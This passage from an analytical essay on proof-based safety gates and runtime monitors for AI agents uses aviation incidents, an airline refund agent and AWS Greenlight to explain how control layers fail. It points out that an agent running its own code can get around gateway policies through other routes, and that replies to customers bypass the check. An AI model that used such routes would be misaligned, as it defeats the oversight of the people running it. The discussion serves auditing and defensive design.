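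An incident on an Airbus A340 shows how a shared mechanism can make a backup ineffective. In February 2005, two engines stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps between the tanks, and the one judged healthier was in charge. On this flight, it could not send commands to the pumps. A separate fuel monitor could generate a low-fuel warning, but the aircraft's warning computer suppressed that warning unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms. The crew declared an emergency and landed safely in Amsterdam.

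The backup relied on the same mistaken judgement of the computers' health as the system it was meant to check. The airline would take a similar risk if its monitor skipped every lookup that the gate had cleared. Inspecting one in a hundred of these 80,000 lookups would raise only about eight more false alarms a month and might reveal something the proof had missed.

Littlewood and Rushby also argue that a monitor should check the properties that matter for the safety of the whole system, because critical software usually does what its detailed requirements specify, and the mistake is often in the requirements. On the A340, a monitor could have checked how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would probably have revealed the problem much earlier in the flight. The airline could compare each day's refunds with the list of passengers who boarded. This would identify anyone who had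 both flown and been refunded, whichever part of the system failed.

### Whether a guaranteed system still needs watching

Hatfield-Dodds thinks runtime monitoring is an excellent idea, but says it would be "entirely pointless" for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. He takes the plans for monitoring as a sign that supporters of guaranteed safe AI don't quite believe their own claim.

Ammann argues that a monitor is still useful when a system has a safety guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the world model, which the monitor checks. Littlewood and Rushby had made the same point about aircraft a decade earlier. They wrote that a monitor is redundant if the argument for a system's safety is sound, and that the monitor's purpose is to protect against the possibility that the argument is flawed.

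Hatfield-Dodds is therefore right that a monitor would be useless to someone certain of both the proof and its assumptions. But hardly anyone has grounds for such certainty, and a small doubt is enough to justify a monitor. Suppose the engineer who proved that her heated tank stays below 50°C thinks there is a 1% chance that her error band is wrong this year. If a monitor would catch 90% of the resulting failures in time, the risk of overheating falls from at most 1% to at most 0.1%.

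For this to work, the system must have something safe to do when an assumption fails. Suppose a stuck valve lets hot liquid into the tank while the heater is off. The temperature rises when the engineer's model predicts it will fall, so the monitor can detect the problem within a minute, perhaps well before the tank reaches its limit. But her backup plan was to turn off the heater, which is already off. She needs a second plan that doesn't depend on the broken assumption, such as closing the inlet or draining the tank. The monitor also needs its own thermometer, or one faulty sensor could mislead both it and the controller.

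A monitor of assumptions can also do harm. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, whose pilots were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor on the aircraft treated any roll reading above 40 degrees per second as implausible and therefore as a sign that a data connection had failed. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor, working exactly as specified, triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main instruments for a while during the recovery attempt.

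The airline could make a milder version of this mistake by suspending all cancellations whenever the database disagrees with the airport's departure records. A storm that delays half the fleet would produce many such disagreements, just when thousands of customers have a right to cancel. Passing the affected customers to staff would do less harm than suspending everything, although staff would be busy too. Littlewood and Rushby recommend weighing the harm from a false alarm against the harm from a missed failure before choosing what a monitor should trigger.

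The dispute is also about the word "guaranteed". One participant who works on guaranteed safe AI described it as a source of some slices of Swiss cheese, not a complete solution. If others agreed, he said, the name was a misnomer, because people don't expect a guarantee to have holes. Another participant replied that the whole portfolio of methods could be Swiss cheese even if guaranteed safe AI alone was not meant that way.

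Dung and Mai would treat a proof as a safety layer that can also fail, because the formal definition of safety may be too narrow or the proven system may perform too poorly for anyone to use.

The word "guarantee" fits the theorem better than it fits the system in use. Specialists will probably remember that the guarantee is relative to a world model, but a customer or a minister may not. The airline could avoid the problem by stating this condition with the result. It could say that its agent can't cancel a trip that the database lists as departed, and that staff check the database against the airport's records.

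### Complacency and weak layers

A proof might make people less careful about whatever it leaves out. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries whose developers had formally verified parts of the code. Nine were in code that the proofs did not cover, and one of these caused real decryption failures in a part of Signal's protocol. The other four were in the specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant and a false proof about how the code stores data. Kobeissi argues that such libraries can give false assurance when their developers don't make clear which code is verified.

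A week after Kobeissi submitted the first version of the paper, Bhargavan (2026) gave the verifiers' side in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He wrote that his team had always explained its assumptions and limitations to users and customers, but he acknowledged the temptation to simplify such claims for a larger audience and said the team had begun to revise its documentation. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but the two projects differed in how clearly they documented the limits of their proofs and whether they reran the proofs as the code changed.

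These bugs are good evidence that the label "verified" can mislead, but weaker evidence of complacency. A count of bugs doesn't show that anyone tested less or ignored a warning because of a proof.

Human reviewers can become complacent too. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reports that Eric Brandwine of Amazon thinks people are inconsistent and that having a person in the loop isn't necessarily the gold standard. He gives the example of an emergency room nurse who responds to every alarm on her first day but becomes less disciplined after weeks of false ones. This is an expert's opinion, not a measurement, but it fits the airline's situation, where 37 of every 38 alarms are false once the gate is in place.

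In the earlier figures, the monitor with the gate misses 3 harmful actions and flags 27. If tired reviewers approve 7 of those 27, 10 harmful actions get through, as many as with attentive reviewers and no gate, even though the gate worked perfectly. The airline can protect its reviewers' attention by reducing false alarms, as in the third row of the table. It can also insert a few harmful actions from old cases among the alarms and measure how many the reviewers catch.

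Having many layers can encourage a different kind of carelessness, because the owner of each safeguard can excuse its faults by pointing to the others. Both fuel computers on the A340 had known faults before the flight, but they met the minimum requirements for take-off. Each fault may have seemed acceptable because the aircraft had another computer and a separate warning device. Similarly, the team running the airline's monitor might tolerate a 10% miss rate because of the gate, while the engineer responsible for the gate might leave out a difficult rule because of the monitor.

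The airline could adapt a remedy from Sizewell B, where the primary protection system had to meet a target of no more than one failure per 1,000 demands, even though it had a secondary system as backup. The airline could set a similar target for each layer and test that layer on a copy of the live system with the other layers switched off. Garman's call for stress tests of controls supports this approach. Testing layers separately would not reveal failures with a shared cause, so the airline would also have to test all the layers together against deliberate faults, such as a flight database that is an hour out of date.

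## Judging a claim that an AI agent is proven safe

The airline's engineer knows the limits of her gate because she wrote it. A company that buys a gate from a supplier lacks that knowledge, and so do auditors and regulators. They don't have to follow the mathematics, since a machine can check a proof. But they do have to find out what the proof is about and whether it still describes the system in use. Eight questions cover most of this:

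| Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| 1. Which property does the proof establish? | The exact rule, with cases it allows and cases it forbids |
| 2. Which model of the system does it describe? | A list of the tools, and what the model says each one does |
| 3. What does it assume about the world? | The assumptions in plain words, and who checks them |
| 4. Who wrote the rules? | The source of each rule and the person who approved it |
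| 5. Which software do people have to trust? | A list of the components that no proof covers |
| 6. Does every action pass through the check? | An attempt to reach the tools by another route |
| 7. What happens after a change? | The version the proof covers, and a record of later proofs |
| 8. What watches everything else? | Miss rates for the monitors, and who responds to alarms |

The order saves work. If the rule is wrong, it hardly matters whether every action passes through the check.

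### How AWS Greenlight works

In December 2026, AWS released a preview of Greenlight, a service that uses automated reasoning to keep AI agents within a company's rules. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* describes how it works:

1. Greenlight denies the agent all tools and network connections by default, and the customer chooses which ones to allow.
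2. A language model drafts rules from material that the customer selects, such as procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls.
3. Automated reasoning finds rules that conflict and routes to resources that the customer hasn't approved.
4. The customer's staff see which scenarios and recorded calls a proposed change would block, and decide whether to accept it.
5. Greenlight installs the approved rules outside the agent's harness, in one of two places. AgentCore Gateway sits between an agent and its tools, and Strands Box is an open-source sandbox that the agent runs inside. Calls that break a rule don't go through.

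Delta Air Lines plans to use the service to verify that its agents follow the airline's policies. LoanLogics, which sells mortgage audit technology, wants to check its agents against thousands of policies from government agencies, investors and banks. There are no customer results to judge the service by yet.

### The property and the model

In InfoCom's *Shawn Bice, VP of AI Services AWS* (2026), Bice, the AWS vice president in charge of the service, compares an agent's rules to those of chess, where a piece can move only in certain ways. His example is also an airline, where an agent that can book, change and cancel tickets might have a rule never to leave a passenger without a way to travel.

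"Never strands a passenger" is only partly a "never" rule of the kind a gate can enforce. If a storm grounds the last flight of the day, the passenger is stranded even though the agent has done nothing, and blocking tool calls won't find her a seat. A gate could enforce a narrower rule, that the agent may not cancel a confirmed booking until it has confirmed a replacement. But that rule would also stop a customer from cancelling to get her money back, so it needs an exception. A buyer who sees only "never strands a passenger" in a sales document can't tell which of these rules the supplier has proved.

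Even a very short rule can guarantee less than it seems to. AgentCore Gateway enforces rules through Policy, a service that AWS made generally available in March 2026. The rules are written in AWS's Cedar language. In the documentation for Policy, AWS translates a sentence allowing a refund agent to process refunds of less than $500 into a rule with the condition `context.input.amount < 500`. This limits each refund but not the total, so an agent could pay the same customer $499 ten times. A rule that caps the total has to take earlier refunds into account. In August, AWS released Dogwood, which Strands Box uses, as a language for rules that can refer to an agent's past actions and their outcomes.

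The second question is what the model covers. According to UA.News' *AWS launches Greenlight service for controlling AI agents*, which relays a Fortune report, Bice said the service should make it possible to verify every combination of an agent's actions within a specified model. This goes well beyond testing because it includes combinations no developer thought of. But the model also has to describe what each tool does.

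Suppose the formal model treats `change_flight` as a single step that swaps one confirmed seat for another. A verifier can then prove that no sequence of calls leaves a passenger without a seat. But if the real function releases the old seat before it requests the new one, and the new flight fills up in between, the passenger ends up with neither. The proof is still valid, but only for the formal model, which doesn't match the code. An auditor can check for such mismatches by comparing the formal model with the code for the tools that could do the most harm, especially what happens when a function fails halfway.

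Several agents working on the same flights would make such collisions more likely. AWS plans to add support for multi-agent systems, so for now a buyer who runs several agents should ask whether the proof for each one accounts for the other agents' actions.

### The assumptions and the authors

The $500 rule also assumes that the refund tool works in dollars. The English sentence has a dollar sign, but the Cedar rule has only the number 500. If the tool uses the customer's own currency, a refund of 499 Kuwaiti dinars would pass the check, although it is worth more than $1,500. No solver would detect this, because the formula contains nothing about currencies.

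The supplier should be able to list assumptions like this one, and an empty list is a bad sign. Each assumption should have someone responsible for checking it. For the airline, the list would include the units of every amount, the accuracy of the flight database and the method of identifying customers.

A language model drafts Greenlight's rules. It can also infer rules from what agents did in the past, to catch practices that nobody wrote down. This could save a company a great deal of work, but it could also turn an old mistake into a rule. If the airline's agent has been refunding flown tickets for a year without anyone noticing, such refunds will look normal in its logs.

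The preview of blocked calls helps staff find rules that are too strict. To find rules that are too weak, they also need to see calls the rules would allow, including some that have never happened. An auditor can ask for a sample of both kinds of call, and for the sentence in the company's policy that each rule came from.

Even within AWS, accounts differ on how much work this takes. Computertrends, a Czech trade magazine, notes that the announcement describes drafting rules in minutes or hours. When asked how long a company would need to convert its policies, Bice declined to give a general estimate. The legal and finance departments, for example, may have contradictory requirements. Greenlight can help find the contradiction, but people have to resolve it. Bice's caution seems better founded than the announcement, given the person-hours that reviewers spent on a single refund policy in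 the study of Automated Reasoning checks, a related AWS product. In *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), which announces an update to that product, AWS acknowledges that the quality of the results depends on how well the customer defines the policy.

### The software and the routes around it

Some of the software behind the gate has its own proofs. Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees* quotes Amazon as saying that it uses Lean to prove the policy language in AgentCore correct. This is an advantage over a hastily written gate, because a fault in the language's rules for combining "permit" and "forbid" would make every policy written in it suspect.

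A proof about a language doesn't cover the gateway that intercepts the calls, the system that identifies the agent and the customer, or the tools themselves, so the buyer still has to trust them. A buyer who chooses Strands Box should ask for separate evidence about Dogwood and the sandbox. In the InfoCom interview, Bice points out that AWS has used similar methods for more than ten years in critical systems such as identity and encryption. That record is good evidence that AWS knows how to do this work, but only weak evidence about a new product in preview.

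On the sixth question, AWS's security blog gives sound advice, which is to place the controls where the harness runs the tools. Brooker (2026), who worked on the AgentCore policy service, writes that with the rules in the gateway, "No errant prompt, context, or memory can bypass this policy."

That is true of an agent whose only way out is the gateway. An agent that can run its own code may have other ways out. AWS warns in its computing blog that without isolation, an agent can get around policies at the runtime level, so it recommends running such code in separate virtual machines. An auditor can test for this by logging in to the environment where the agent runs, then trying to open the database with the agent's credentials and trying to reach an outside website. If either attempt works, the proof about the gateway doesn't cover everything the agent can do.

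Replies to customers may also bypass the gate, since in many systems they go straight to the chat window and never become tool calls.

### Changes and the remainder

If a proof covers every call that any model could make, the company can replace the language model without repeating the proof. Most other changes require a new check. A new tool adds new combinations of actions, and an edit to an existing tool can make the proof's description of that tool wrong. So the buyer should ask for a record that links each proof to a version of the rules, the tools and the gate, and whether the system blocks deployment when the versions don't match.

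After deployment, a company can also give Greenlight records of recent activity, and it suggests rule updates for people to approve. Each suggestion may look harmless while the rules gradually become looser. If a $500 refund limit rises by 10% a month because customers keep asking for slightly more than it allows, it reaches about $1,570 after a year. It would help to compare the current rules with the original ones from time to time, as well as with last month's.

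The last question concerns harm that the rules don't mention. In 2025 Amazon announced AgentCore Evaluations, a companion to its policy service that lets developers continuously inspect an agent's behaviour. Bice wants people to supervise agents without approving each action, which would be impractical at the scale he has in mind. If an agent makes 100,000 booking changes a day and a person needs 30 seconds to approve each one, the airline needs about 104 people working eight-hour shifts. But supervision works only if something directs the supervisor to the right cases, and a gate doesn't flag actions that its rules allow.

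### The launch claims and the arithmetic

Garman, the AWS chief executive, made a stronger claim when he introduced the service. ITWeb reports that he said the mathematics behind Greenlight leaves "no chance of misinterpretation" and no way for an agent to violate "a specified rule". TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'* quotes the company's launch post as saying that agents with Greenlight "can be trusted with even high-stakes tasks".

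Bice was more careful in his interview with Computertrends. He said that the proof holds only for the policies and the system that an organisation has specified and modelled, that there is no magic solution for AI safety, and that Greenlight is one tool among several. He also recommended several layers of control to InfoCom and described security as a responsibility that AWS shares with its customers.

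The two men partly agree, since Garman's claim is about "a specified rule". If the rule is correct, the model is accurate and the gate is the only route to the tools, an agent can't break the rule. "No chance of misinterpretation" is harder to defend because, although a solver won't misread a formula, a language model may misread the sentence the formula came from. The proof also doesn't support "high-stakes tasks", because an agent can obey every rule and still do such a task badly. A buyer would be better off with Bice's version in the contract.

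Garman also offered a calculation to show why a small error rate matters. He said that an error rate of 0.1% across 1,000 loops leaves about a 35% chance of success. The exact figure is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 36.8%, so his number is slightly low but close enough. The calculation makes two assumptions, that errors are independent and that a single error ruins the whole task. Different assumptions give very different results:

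| Assumption about errors | Chance that the task succeeds |
|---|---|
| Independent, and each one is fatal | 37% |
| Independent, but the agent notices and repairs nine in ten | 90% |
| Fatal, but they come in bursts of ten | about 90% |
| All of them fall in one run in 1,000, which fails completely | 99.9% |

The average error rate is 0.1% in every row. Real agents probably fall in between. They can often recover from a failed search, for instance, but not from a payment to the wrong account. Their errors also tend to cluster, since one misunderstanding can spoil many later steps. For a given average rate, clustering leaves more runs free of errors but makes the bad runs worse.

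A gate would not raise the figure to 100% either, because some errors, such as a booking for the wrong Tuesday, break no stated rule. If three-quarters of an agent's errors do break a rule, and the agent gets the step right on its next try whenever the gate blocks one, the error rate falls to 0.025% and the chance of success over 1,000 independent steps rises to 78%.

Bice's own calculation requires fewer assumptions. He told Computertrends that if an agent makes 100,000 booking changes a day and 1% go wrong, 1,000 passengers could be stranded. The daily average would be the same if the errors came in clusters, although some days would be much worse than others. He does assume that every error strands somebody, but this is still the better argument for strict controls because it measures harm rather than failed tasks.

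### What standards and law require

Aviation has the most developed rules on when a proof can replace a test. American and European regulators accept the DO-178C standard for aircraft software, and its supplement DO-333 covers formal methods. RTCA, a US standards organisation, published both in 2011. Under DO-333, a manufacturer may use a proof to meet some objectives that would otherwise require testing. The manufacturer must show that the method is sound, justify its assumptions, and show that the formal requirements correctly express the original ones. It must still run tests on the aircraft's own computer, because a proof about code can't establish that the code works with the actual hardware. Airbus had already replaced some unit tests with proofs for software on the A380.

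These conditions closely match the first five audit questions, which is some evidence that the questions are practical. A language model would not easily fit the standard, because DO-178C calls for developers to trace code back to a requirement, and nobody can do that for one of a billion learned parameters. A gate written in ordinary code would fit much better. An auditor could borrow from DO-333 to judge a gate, even though no law requires it for an airline's website.

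ISO/IEC 24029-2, a 2023 standard specific to neural networks, describes how to use formal methods to assess their robustness. One property it covers is stability, meaning that the output stays the same, or nearly so, across a stated range of inputs. The standard sets no pass mark, so "assessed under ISO/IEC 24029-2" means little unless the property and range are also given. It would suit the small network that scores the airline's refund claims for fraud, but it would not help much with the language model, because rewording a request isn't a small numerical change.

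The EU's AI Act is binding, but it doesn't require proof of safety. Under Article 15, high-risk AI systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The systems must also resist manipulation and cope with errors and faults, for which the Act suggests backups or fail-safe plans. A provider could offer a proof as evidence alongside test results.

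These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as those that assess a person's creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The airline's refund agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but an agent that decides who gets a mortgage probably is. The Act also requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, so providers of high-risk systems will need an answer to the seventh question whether or not they use proofs.

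### Who wants stronger requirements

At present, critics usually have to show that an AI system is dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues, who defined guaranteed safe AI, would instead require the developer of a sufficiently dangerous system to show that its risk is below a level society accepts. The case for this is strong for systems that could do irreversible harm, since waiting for a failure would be a poor way to find out that they are dangerous. But the proposal leaves open what evidence should count, so a regulator could place the burden of proof on developers and still accept tests, expert judgement and proofs together.

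*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), by Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and others, is less demanding. It sets research priorities and proposes no legal duty. It divides the work into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after release, and treats these as layers of defence in depth. Verification is part of building trustworthy systems, so the document supports more research on formal methods but doesn't make them a condition of release.

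In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs, which produce the most capable models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain has required them for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster. A safety case can include a proof, but it must also justify the proof's assumptions, which are the subject of the audit questions.

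Before a training run, the model doesn't exist, so nobody can prove anything about how it will behave. Developers could prove something about the training environment, for example that the network rules leave no path from the training machines to the internet. The evaluators who wrongly believed their agents had no internet access would have benefited from such a proof only if it had described the real network. A safety case should therefore include the proof, the date somebody compared it with the actual configuration, and a plan for stopping the run if the two differ.

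### What a duty to prove might encourage

One objection to any legal requirement for proof is that it would favour narrow systems. Companies would build more agents with only three tools, because those can meet the requirement and a general assistant can't. Supporters may reply that this is the purpose, at least where the harm could be severe, and the reply is convincing for a machine that makes DNA. But the law would also remove a useful assistant that helps people write letters, to prevent mostly small harms, and people might turn to unregulated systems instead. The requirement would be easier to defend if it applied to particular actions, such as moving money or controlling equipment, and not to the model behind them.

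The other objection is that companies would produce proofs to satisfy the regulator and choose properties that are easy to prove. This can easily happen even by accident, as in the port of CompCert, where more than a thousand theorem statements turned into "True". A company under pressure to show a certificate would have a reason not to check the theorem statements closely.

Safety cases have gone wrong this way before. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its makers and the Ministry of Defence had recently completed a safety case for it. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. They missed the design faults that probably caused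 the fire.

This warning about how people use evidence applies to test reports as much as to proofs. A regulator can make box-ticking harder by choosing some of the properties itself and by having someone other than the supplier look for cases that the rules wrongly allow. For the airline, that person might start by asking for a refund on a flight that has just left.
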